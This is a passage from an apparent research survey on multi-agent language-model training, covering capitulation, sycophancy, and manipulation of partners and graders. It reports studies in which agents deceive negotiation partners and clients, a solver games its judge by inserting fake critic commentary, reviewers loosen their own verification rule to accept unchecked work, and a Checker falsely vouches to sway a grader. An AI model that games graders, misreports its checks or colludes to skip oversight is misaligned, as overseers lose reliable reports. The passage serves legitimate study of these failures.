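Liang and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team reaches the threshold. One condition is that $\rho/n$ exceeds the highest marginal cost of effort. This condition rules out much of Holmström's problem by assumption, at least for the last agent, whose effort raises the final score directly. In the example, an equal split corresponds to $\rho = 1$, and checking becomes worthwhile once $\rho$ passes 1.5. At $\rho = 2$, each agent receives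 the full shared reward. The proof also assumes that a language model never returns an empty reply, but ReMA's reasoner did.

Another weakness is that $c_i$ measures how good an agent's message is rather than how much the agent improved on what came before. An agent that repeats a correct answer it has seen earns the same $c_i$ as one that worked it out, with less effort. The incentive term is therefore poorly suited to the MARL kind of laziness, where agents copy each other.

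The mechanism reportedly raised the GSM8K score of a chain of three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 77% to 94% when each copy saw only the previous message. But one copy working alone, given a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 92%, so most of the gain only brought the chain back to the level of a single copy. The comparison also switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra incentive. Measuring that would require a comparison with a team trained on the plain shared reward. And the training adjusts a small controller that chooses settings for each model's output, so the results provide little evidence about updating the models' own weights turn by turn.

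The same experiments include a case where an agent should have contributed less. When SmolLM2, a model about a fifth the size of its two partners, went last, the team scored between 44% and 56% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Qwen3-8B alone scored 66% or 67%. SmolLM2 did contribute in those teams, but a lazy agent that copied Qwen's answer would probably have done better.

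## Capitulation and premature agreement

*Capitulation* is giving up a position without getting a good reason to, as when an agent works out a correct answer and then drops it because its partner keeps disagreeing. Dropping a correct answer this way does more harm than copying a stronger partner, which may help the team. It also differs from free-riding, because the agent has already done the work that the team loses.

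### Capitulation and its lookalikes

An agent can abandon a position without capitulating. A Drafter that withdraws an answer after the Checker points out an arithmetic slip has updated on a good argument. In a negotiation, where neither side is simply right, an agent may compromise by giving up one point to gain another. Capitulation also differs from sycophancy, which is a tendency rather than an act at a particular turn. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between debating agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned job. A sycophantic agent may agree from its first message and so never have a position to give up. An agent without this tendency may still capitulate, for instance because its reward depends on closing a deal.

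To tell capitulation from a real change of mind, a researcher can replay the dialogue with the partner's reasons removed and only its insistence left. An agent that still gives way did not need the reasons. (For a compromise, the replay also has to remove whatever the partner offered in return.)

In an experiment by Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), *Who Convinced Whom?*, three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and reconsidered. Where two copies disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's whole message, only its final answer, only its reasoning, or nothing. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seeing only the final answer multiplied the odds that a copy would switch to that answer by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The larger figure probably includes some of the effect of the answer itself, since reasoning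 usually reveals the answer it supports.

Not all of that 1.8 is capitulation, because an answer given without an explanation is still evidence. The Checker that repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones objects correctly to 20% of all drafts and incorrectly to 3%. Its objections are therefore right 87% of the time, and the Drafter should usually accept one even without an explanation. The unskilled Checker, which repairs one wrong draft in ten and spoils one right draft in five, is right in only 25% of its objections. How readily an agent should change its answer therefore depends on its partner's reliability. The models that Batra and colleagues tested took this into account. Describing a peer's track record as strong instead of poor had a larger effect on all three models than describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public.

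Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence. A stricter test of capitulation would therefore be to state the objection once without any supporting argument, repeat it more firmly, and count only the agents that give in only after the repetition.

Reading the transcript can't replace such a test, because in many debates the agent chooses its new answer before it writes its explanation for the change. Batra and colleagues also took agents that changed their answer after reading their peers' messages, and forced each to answer before it had written any reasoning of its own. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 22% of the agents that changed their answer without seeing a peer's message.

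### A reward that requires agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, Qwen3-14B, to settle conflicts of values by negotiating with a copy of itself. The model works through 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two critical patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. The two agents receive opposing personas from a list of 25 pairs. One persona might insist on the cheapest option and the other on the best result. Only the first agent is trained. The second is a frozen copy of the current model, a common arrangement in self-play that a later section covers.

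The agents exchange messages for at most seven rounds, with one message each per round. After every round, GPT-4o-mini reads the latest exchange and judges whether the two have agreed on a single concrete plan. If they have, the first agent writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores the text from 0 to 5. The score measures "Collective Agency", the researchers' own objective, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the agents have not agreed after seven rounds, the reward is zero. GRPO then compares eight runs on the same dilemma with the same personas, and applies each run's advantage to every token of the dialogue, but not to the write-up. (As printed, the loss also covers the frozen partner's messages, although the paper describes only the first agent as trainable. If the code does the same, a concession earns the same credit whichever side makes it.)

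During training, the agreement rate on held-out dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge, GPT-5.2, compared pairs of final texts on how well they resolved the conflict. It preferred the trained model to the original in 57% of comparisons when the models always chose their most likely next token, and in 63% when they sampled. Against a model trained alone for the same objective, the figures were 68% and 73%, respectively. The 57% figure is weak evidence because it varied by about ten points between repeated runs, but the other three are more reliable.

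These results could mean that the agents learned to make proposals that satisfy both sides sooner, or that they learned to give in sooner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, but their safeguards against it are weak. The agreement judge's instructions rule out unwilling surrender, such as "fine, whatever", but the judge sees only the last exchange, so an agent that willingly drops its earlier position will pass. The printed scoring prompt contains the dilemma, the two personas and the final text, but not the dialogue. The first agent has access to both personas when it writes that text, and it can describe a one-sided settlement as balanced.

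The comparison model trained alone on open-ended questions, with no reward for agreeing, yet it also settled faster than the original model, in about 1.7 rounds instead of 2.1. The negotiation-trained model needed about 1.6. GPT-5.2 preferred the comparison model's resolutions to the original's only about 40% of the time. So most of the gain in speed can arise without any reward for agreement, and it can come with worse settlements.

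One published dialogue shows what premature agreement can look like. A therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. They quickly settle on guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which, according to the write-up, "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". Neither agent asks what happens if the client refuses, which is the only case in which their aims conflict. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticized for promising too much about exoneration.

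The training scores were not very reliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues that had ended in agreement, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5.2's average score did rise with each step on GPT-4o-mini's scale, so the two judges' scores followed roughly the same trend, but many of the differences between individual runs must have been specific to one judge.

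### When giving in earns more

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can hold out for a better plan or give in. If it holds out, the agents agree only 80% of the time, on a plan that scores 5. If it gives in, they agree 98% of the time, on a plan that scores 4.5. With zero reward for failing to agree, the average reward is 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 for holding out and 4.5 × 0.98 = 4.41 for giving in. Training therefore favours giving in, even though the agreed plans are worse.

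Giving in raises the expected reward by 0.41 in this example, so exact credit for each message would still favor it (see the section on counterfactual comparisons). Giving in is the better choice because a failed negotiation earns zero. If failure earned more than about 2.3 points, holding out would be better. Whether zero is the right score depends on how bad failure would be outside training. Two agents that must schedule an operation tonight may need any workable plan, while two that are reviewing a contract could report their disagreement to a person. Anantaprayoon and colleagues already generate a final text for failed negotiations when they evaluate the model, so they could also score those texts during training.

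The 80% also depends on the partner. If the partner is a copy that has learned to give in, holding out will succeed more often, and once it succeeds more than 88% of the time, it earns more than giving in. So training against copies doesn't necessarily end with everybody giving in.

GRPO's normalization strengthens the pressure to agree on hard dilemmas. Suppose four runs in a group of eight score 5 and four score 4, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If one of the runs that scored 4 instead fails to reach agreement and scores 0, the mean drops to 4 and the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.58. The advantages become +0.63 for a score of 5, 0 for a score of 4, and −2.53 for the failure. A single failure therefore shrinks the gap between a good agreement and a mediocre one from 2 to 0.63, so the update mostly teaches the agent to avoid failing. In training, about 3% of runs failed,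 with an average advantage of −1.69. When one persona wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted an element of chaos, the agents agreed only 82.5% of the time.

### Capitulation before any team training

A model may capitulate even before it is trained in a team. Most of the evidence comes from debates in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The models in the following studies had not trained together, unlike those in MAPoRL, a method discussed later with self-play.

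In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three for two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority answer in all ten groupings by 0.8 to 8 points, though the smaller drops are within the noise. Across the study, agents that changed their answer went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it.

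The researchers then told the agents in their prompts that a correct answer would earn a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that they should maximize their payoff. The agents still abandoned at least as many correct answers as before, and in many cases more. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result does not show that training on correctness would fail. The agents may have been unable to tell which argument was sound, in which case telling them to care about correctness would not help.

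Debate also leads stronger models into errors. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated 4,158 difficult exam questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The share was 35% in law and 12% in mathematics. These shares overstate capitulation because they include questions on which none of the three models began with the right answer.

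Debate also worked in the same data. At least 1,356 of the disputed questions, or 69%, must have ended in unanimous agreement on the right answer, because only 138 of all the questions ended without unanimity. *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 debated questions about cause and effect, likewise found that debate improved disputed answers far more often than it worsened them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents defended a correct minority position more readily than they corrected a wrong one, even though majority pressure suppressed independent corrections. Training an agent never to give way would therefore prevent good changes of mind as well as bad ones.

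Some agents change their answer whenever they have to think again, so Batra and colleagues compared debate with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. Debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reflection did. In two models, debate was only about one point more accurate than a simple vote taken beforehand, and the half-point gain in the third was inconclusive.

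An agent can abandon a correct answer without capitulating to its peers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates between ten copies of the same small model. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of Ministral-3-8B abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' answers. But they seldom adopted the most common answer, and they agreed with each other less than copies that revised their work alone. The team's accuracy was 48% when the copies worked alone, 31% when they read solutions to unrelated problems and 21% when they debated. Well over half of the loss appeared when the copies read only unrelated solutions, so they seem to have been more confused than compliant. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B followed the majority much more often, yet they abandoned only 7% of their correct answers and corrected 19% of their wrong ones.

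Yao and colleagues try to measure compliance directly by having GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoes the others. Across their CommonsenseQA settings, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct positions. But the two measures overlap, because an agent that switches to its partner's answer scores high on both. They also report that when one agent began right and another wrong, up to 86% of debates did not end in agreement on the right answer. That figure includes debates in which the agents never agreed.

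Instructing debaters to be more or less agreeable had a modest effect. The researchers gave each debater one of eight personas, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best combinations were often mixed. For any given pair of models, the best and worst combinations of personas differed in accuracy by at most 5.9 points.

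### Finding the cause in a trained team

If a team capitulates after training, there are three likely causes. The model may have learned the habit in earlier training, when people rated agreeable answers highly. The team's reward may favour agreement, as in the example with 4.0 and 4.41. Or the training rule may have given a surrender credit for a success it did not cause. Suppose a Checker raises a correct objection, the Drafter fixes the answer, and the Checker then says the original was fine. If the grader scores only the corrected answer, the run succeeds, and training makes both the objection and the surrender more likely.

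Misattributing credit by chance can reinforce pointless stubbornness as easily as premature agreement. Repeated training runs should therefore drift in different directions, and larger groups should reduce the drift. Dividing by the number of turns would consistently favour quick agreement, but *Learning to Negotiate* gives every token in a group the same weight, so that bias cannot explain the faster agreements it reports.

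To separate the causes, a developer could train four versions of the same model. Two would earn nothing without agreement, and two would have their failed negotiations scored on merit. Within each pair, one version would apply the run's score to every message, and the other would estimate a separate credit for each message, for example by replaying the dialogue from that point. The developer would run the insistence test before and after training, with several training runs per version. The causes predict different results for the rate of capitulation:

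| Main cause | Before team training | With failed negotiations scored on merit | With separate credit for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | already high | little change | little change |
| Reward for agreement | low | falls | stays high or rises |
| Misattributed success | low | little change | falls |

The last two columns compare each version with one trained on the original reward and shared credit. In real cases, the causes may combine. For example, a model that already tends to agree will give in more often, so a reward for agreement will reinforce the habit sooner. The test also needs a second half in which the partner offers a valid correction, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the first half. Anantaprayoon and colleagues varied neither the reward for failed negotiations nor how credit was assigned to each message, so their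 results cannot show which cause was responsible.

### Rewards for stability and early agreement

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, reward debaters directly for sticking to their answers and for agreeing with each other. They first observed that debates with a wrong result contain more changes of mind and more disagreement than successful ones. Their method, uncertainty-driven policy optimization (UDPO), turns these warning signs into penalties. For $N$ agents that answer once and then debate for $T$ rounds, two of the reward terms are

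$$r_{\text{intra}} = 1-\frac{\text{number of answer changes}}{N(T-1)}, \qquad r_{\text{inter}} = 1-\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is the share of pairs of agents that disagree in round $t$. A third term rewards a confident, undivided final vote, and a fourth rewards the team if the majority answer is correct.

The first two terms work against each other, because an agent that changes its answer lowers the team's stability, while one that continues to disagree lowers its agreement. Suppose five agents debate for five rounds, and one has the right answer while the other four share a wrong one. If the dissenter gives in after the opening answers, stability and agreement add up to 0.95 + 0.93 = 1.88. If it holds out and wins the others over in the third round, the sum is only 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, because four agents have changed their answer and the disagreement lasted longer.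 If it holds out alone to the end, the sum is 1.00 + 0.60 = 1.60.

With equal weights, holding out lowers a dissenter's reward by 0.28 whether or not it persuades the others, and only the correctness term can make up for that. If that term also has a weight of 1, the dissenter needs a better than 28% chance of persuading them. The real threshold is higher, because the third term penalizes a divided final vote. UDPO also gives larger stability and agreement weights to agents that showed more uncertainty in a warm-up phase. One measure of uncertainty is disagreement with the other agents, so an agent that often dissents is pushed harder to conform, even if it is often right.

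With five different models debating, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68% to 92%, while a standard team version of PPO reached 74%. When two of the five agents were made to insert plausible errors, the trained team scored 69% and the untrained one 42%, so training had not just taught the agents to follow whoever disagreed with them. Removing any one of the stability, agreement or confidence terms lowered the GSM8K score by 4 to 8 points. But all three ablations kept the correctness term, so they do not show what agents would learn from the other terms without it. The value dilemmas in *Learning to Negotiate* have no answer key from which to compute a correctness term.

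Agreement also becomes a poorer sign of correctness once agents influence each other. Batra and colleagues measure this by the number of independent voters that three agents are equivalent to, $3/(1+2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. After twelve rounds of debate on questions the agents had initially disputed, three copies of a model were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after the same amount of solitary reflection. UDPO's agreement term includes the opening answers, which the agents give before reading each other's. Agreement at that stage is the most informative kind, but rewarding it can push different models towards the same first guess, even if it is wrong.

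## Manipulation of partners and graders

*Manipulation* is influencing a partner or grader by means that do not depend on whether the claim is true or the proposal is good. A Drafter that writes "I confirmed this in two sources" without opening either is manipulating the Checker, since the sentence works as well for a wrong draft as for a right one. Manipulation can also cause capitulation, when an agent gives way because its partner has learned what makes it do so.

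### Persuasion, bluffing and error

Honest persuasion also changes what a partner or grader does, but a sound derivation becomes less convincing when the answer is wrong, at least to a reader who follows it. A researcher can therefore keep the wording of a message, swap in a wrong answer, and count how often the partner or grader still accepts it. If acceptance barely falls, it depended mainly on the wording.

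An error can mislead a partner as badly as manipulation can. But a model that misreads its instructions will sometimes understate its own case, whereas a manipulative model tends to mislead in whatever direction earns reward, and manipulation should become more common as the reward for it rises.

Bluffing is deception that the rules of a game allow and the other players expect. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models playing Among Us, a party game that gives some players a reason to lie. All the players know this and can discount what they hear, whereas a Checker that reads "all tests pass" in a code review has no warning that the writer may have a reason to lie.

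Agents can make false statements without exploiting their partners. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five copies of a Llama model repeatedly announced whether they would order a cheap or an expensive meal, and then ordered. Their orders contradicted their announcements in 98.4% of trials, nearly always because they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Each copy earned about 2.99, compared with 2.00 at the game's equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own order. GPT agents contradicted their announcements almost as often but earned exactly 2.00.

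Definitions of manipulation in the wider literature require more than a misleading message. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against relying on covertness, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is obvious. For training, the incentive matters most, because a policy gradient makes a message more likely whenever it increases reward, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention.

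### Two targets and three kinds of reward

An agent can manipulate its partner, which affects what the team does, or the grader, which affects only the score. How much it gains depends on how the agents' rewards relate. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two agents' own scores, the first agent's reward can take the form

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

and the second agent's is the mirror image. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward is shared, at $\lambda = -1$ the agents are opponents, and at $\lambda = 0$ each cares only about its own score, which makes the rewards mixed: both lose if they fail to agree, but each wants the larger part. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that communication is easiest under pure common interest. Much of the evidence on manipulation comes from mixed or opposed rewards, so it can't simply be carried over to a team with a shared one.

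A shared reward seems to rule out manipulating a partner. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target worse off. When two agents share a reward, anything that leaves the partner worse off leaves the manipulator equally worse off.

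Misleading a partner can still raise the team's reward if the partner is bad at its job. The unskilled Checker from the section on free-riding lowers the team's success rate by 8 percentage points when it checks. A Drafter that keeps it from checking by falsely claiming to have verified the answer therefore helps the team, and the shared reward reinforces the false claim. Ward would call this an incentive to cooperate, since the Checker's reward rises too. Once the Checker is competent, the same claim lowers the success rate by 20 points, and training should discourage it. But if the Checker stops checking before then, it won't get the practice it needs to become competent.

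### When vouching pays better than checking

No such limit protects the grader, because it has no stake in the reward. Suppose the Checker vouches for drafts by writing that it has gone through every step and is certain, and the language-model grader from the first section then accepts three quarters of the wrong ones. Vouching earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Neither a plain "looks good" nor an honest report of a real check sways the grader.

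| Checker's turn | Answers that are right | Reward from an exact grader | Reward from the swayed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| vouches | 60% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| checks | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| checks, then vouches | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If the Checker has to choose between checking and vouching, training favours vouching because it raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. About 100 runs of each kind are enough to distinguish this difference from noise, and the next section explains why more precise credit would not reverse it. Vouching also weakens the Drafter's incentive to get the answer right. When the Checker always vouches, a right draft receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0.75, a difference of 0.25, compared with 0.75 in the original example.

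The last row looks more hopeful because checking and then vouching earns the most, but a check now adds only 0.05 to the reward. Detecting that benefit takes about 220 runs of each kind instead of 40, and a length penalty of just over 5% on checked runs would eliminate it.

With an exact grader, vouching for a draft earns no more reward than bland agreement. Vouching could therefore become more common only if training wrongly credited it when the draft happened to be right.

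### Negotiation self-play in 2017 and 2024

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports an early case of learned deception in dialogue. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole pool, and both score zero if they fail to agree, so their interests partly align and partly conflict. The researchers first trained small neural networks to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved one network by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator.

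The researchers froze the partner because updating both agents made the language drift away from English. They also limited drift by training on the human dialogues again after every four reinforcement updates. Drift makes manipulation harder for a person to spot, but it isn't itself manipulation, since two agents that share a private code may understand each other perfectly.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1, and adding a planning step raised it to 8.3. Before each message, the planner drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. But people reached a deal with the planning agent in 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% with the imitator, and often preferred zero points to giving in.

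Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases, but give no count, in which an agent feigned interest in an item worthless to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving that item up. In the published example, the agent valued only the two hats but opened by demanding everything except the ball. The human bluffed too, objecting that the ball would give them nothing when it was worth 2 points to them. The agent then asked for just the hats, and scored 10 to the human's 6. Agents also had a habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. The researchers suggest that the agents had picked up a pattern from the human dialogues, where such words usually ended the bargaining.

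The training rule distributed credit crudely. It multiplied each word's credit by 0.95 for every word that followed, so in a dialogue of about 50 words, the average length among people, the opening words got roughly 8% of the weight of the last. A feint in the opening message would therefore have received little credit. The published feint came from the agent with the planner, which estimated the value of each candidate message separately. This finer-grained estimate didn't prevent the feint and may well have selected it. The feint was consistent with the agent's reward, which was based on its own points.

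Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, ran the same game with GPT-3.5 and all three values of $\lambda$. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average, so they kept or discarded all the messages in a dialogue together, based on its final score. GPT-4 marked messages that misstated an item's value, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an earlier agreement. The proportion of such messages fell from 27% to 6% with mixed rewards and from 24% to 4% with shared rewards.

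This evidence against the idea that self-play encourages lying is weaker than it looks. The untrained model reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games and often invented items, so most of its false messages were probably errors. A large fall in mistakes could hide a modest rise in profitable lies. The shared version is more informative about what the reward favours, because agents there had to know each other's values to find the best division, and they often disclosed them exactly. In the strictly competitive version, the model failed to improve outside self-play, and the researchers give no comparable figure for false messages.

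### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

It is easier to argue that agents are being deceptive when their rewards are opposed. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client, which chose the winner from the bidders' public statements alone, so the bidders were trying to persuade their own grader. GPT-4o also played an auditor, which compared the statements with the private profiles.

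The bidders learned without any change to their weights. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own strategy instructions once. These are the results when the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception:

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
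| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Deception did not begin with the rewriting. Between 84% and 94% of first sessions already contained at least one falsehood, so the revision mostly spread existing habits over more of the conversation. It's also unclear how much of the extra winning came from the extra deception, because the same revision could have improved the bids in other ways. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, with deception in roughly 40% of turns. (These agents were hardly honest, however. The auditor counted more distinct false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi than after the unguided revision, packed into fewer turns.)

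A similar pattern appears when models optimise for a simulated audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Misattribution explains little of the manipulation here, because a bidder that reads the full transcript can infer which statements persuaded the client. The client's choice determines the bidder's reward, and the client cannot see the facts.

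### Reinforcement learning and exploitable partners

Updating an agent's weights by rewarding it for its own profit can also make it less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries. The agent's reward was its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.2 rated a trained buyer's honesty 0.35 points lower than before training, and a trained seller's up to 0.72 points lower. With one training method, the seller's average price rose above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money.

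Training one model to play both sides didn't produce fair deals either. The two agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available gain. In the published example, the agents' messages were as bland as before training, and only their offers became tougher. The lower honesty scores may therefore partly reflect tougher offers rather than false claims.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more clearly. In its game Trust-and-Split, each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players send one message each, then both state how many coins they want. They see each other's hands and demands before the next round, so any lie is exposed. The best joint strategy is to report hands truthfully and let the winner take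 the coins.

Several open models, each trained by GRPO on its own score against itself, still reported their hands correctly but came to demand every coin. When Qwen-2.5-7B was trained against a frozen GPT-5 nano, however, it sometimes misreported who had the winning hand and made a demand in its own favour, which GPT-5 nano accepted. This result comes from a single training run. A frozen partner is easier to exploit because its weights don't change in response to losses.

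In a control experiment from the same study, Piche and colleagues left the algorithm unchanged but rewarded each agent with the sum of both scores. The agents then cooperated fully with each other and reached the maximum joint score. Since the method of assigning credit was the same, the greed came from the reward. But these agents also kept cooperating with greedy agents, which took everything.

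Their remedy for this is *Advantage Alignment*, an earlier algorithm that they adapted to language models. It replaces the agent's advantage at step $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

$A^1$ is the agent's own advantage and $A^2$ its partner's, $\gamma$ discounts across time, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far. If it is positive, the update favours actions that benefit the partner, and if it is negative, actions that hurt the partner. For example, suppose $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and a generous move has $A^1 = -1$ and $A^2 = 3$. If the partner's good treatment has made the sum +2, the move scores −1 + 3 × 2 = +5. If bad treatment has made the sum −2, it scores −7. The partner then learns to treat the agent well, because doing so now earns it more reward.

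In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to copy the other player's last move. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs ended in cooperation. New agents trained against the agents from those six runs could not exploit them and learned to cooperate.

The formula adjusts the advantage by adding the partner's interests to the agent's objective, with a sign that depends on past results, rather than by dividing credit more finely. It is a poor fit for a team with a shared reward, because the two advantages are then equal and the formula only multiplies the usual update by 1 plus a term for past results. After a bad enough start, this multiplier would turn negative and the update would discourage good moves. If vouching misleads the grader, both advantages also contain the same error.

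### Fooling the judge

The clearest evidence that grader manipulation can occur without misattributed credit comes from an agent working alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with a smaller frozen model as judge. The policy's reward was the share of eight judge votes in favour of its solution. Because there was only one agent and it wrote only one visible message, credit could not go to the wrong agent or message.

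During training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver began inserting commentary into its solutions in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which earned 1 − $r$ whenever the solver earned $r$. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Rewarding one agent for exposing the other can therefore protect the grader.

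It also gives the critic a reason to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critics won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge mistook length for substance. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Instructing critics to confirm correct work had no lasting effect, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

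### A shared reward for approving unchecked work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Checker that vouches. Two agents each solve a task and then review the other's work, over ten episodes that both remember. Under the rules, a reviewer may accept work only after receiving the complete work log, but the log is too long for the message limit. After each episode the agents see one joint score, which gives 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct.

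If the partner is right with probability $p$, accepting blindly earns an average of $10p$ points and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. The partner was right 87% of the time, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Untrained agents started by rejecting, read that they had been wrong, and wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule. By the end, both accepted without the log in 65% of episodes.

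A penalty for accepting bad work helps only if it is large enough for the partner's accuracy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong rejection −1, while accepting wrong work earns −(1 + $\lambda_h$), where $\lambda_h$ is the extra penalty. Luo and colleagues show that blind acceptance pays whenever

$$\lambda_h < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

Honest checking is harder to encourage through outcomes alone when the partner is more accurate, because the penalty must be larger. The penalty must exceed 1 for a partner that is 60% accurate, like the Drafter, about 11 for one that is 87% accurate, and 36 for one that is 95% accurate.

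Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it isn't quite manipulation, because neither agent deceives the other and the score correctly records whether the work was right. The reward doesn't account for evidence, which the rule was meant to ensure. Their method bases the reward for a verdict on whether the log arrived, and also assigns credit to each turn separately (a later section covers judges that score single turns). Blind mutual acceptance fell to 1%. Because the new reward and the finer credit were introduced together, this doesn't show that credit assignment alone would have been enough.

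### What would show that a shared reward was the cause

The experiments fall into the following grid, according to how the agents' rewards relate and who decides the score:

| Reward | A fixed rule decides | A model or audience decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Liao and colleagues, cooperative version; Piche and colleagues, summed scores; Luo and colleagues, joint feedback | none |
| Mixed | Lewis and colleagues; Liao and colleagues, original version; Piche and colleagues, own scores; Miceli-Barone and colleagues | none |
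| Opposed | Liao and colleagues, competitive version | Ying and colleagues; El and Zou; Kenton and colleagues, with the critic |

The vouching example belongs in the empty top-right cell. *Learning to Negotiate*, from the previous section, comes close to filling that cell because it trained one of two agents on a language model's score for their joint plan. But its dilemmas have no answer key, so nobody can count how often a false claim earned a high score.

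Researchers could test this directly by training a team on questions whose answers they know but the grader doesn't. One version of the team would earn its shared reward from an exact answer checker, the other from a language model that reads the dialogue. If vouching grows only in the second version, and the reward rises while accuracy falls, the grader's weakness is the likely cause. A third version, in which each message gets its own credit, would separate this from misattribution. Vouching should fade there if it had spread by luck, but survive and probably spread faster if the grader rewards it. Training a single agent to do both jobs would show whether having a team adds to the problem, since Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to fool its judge alone.

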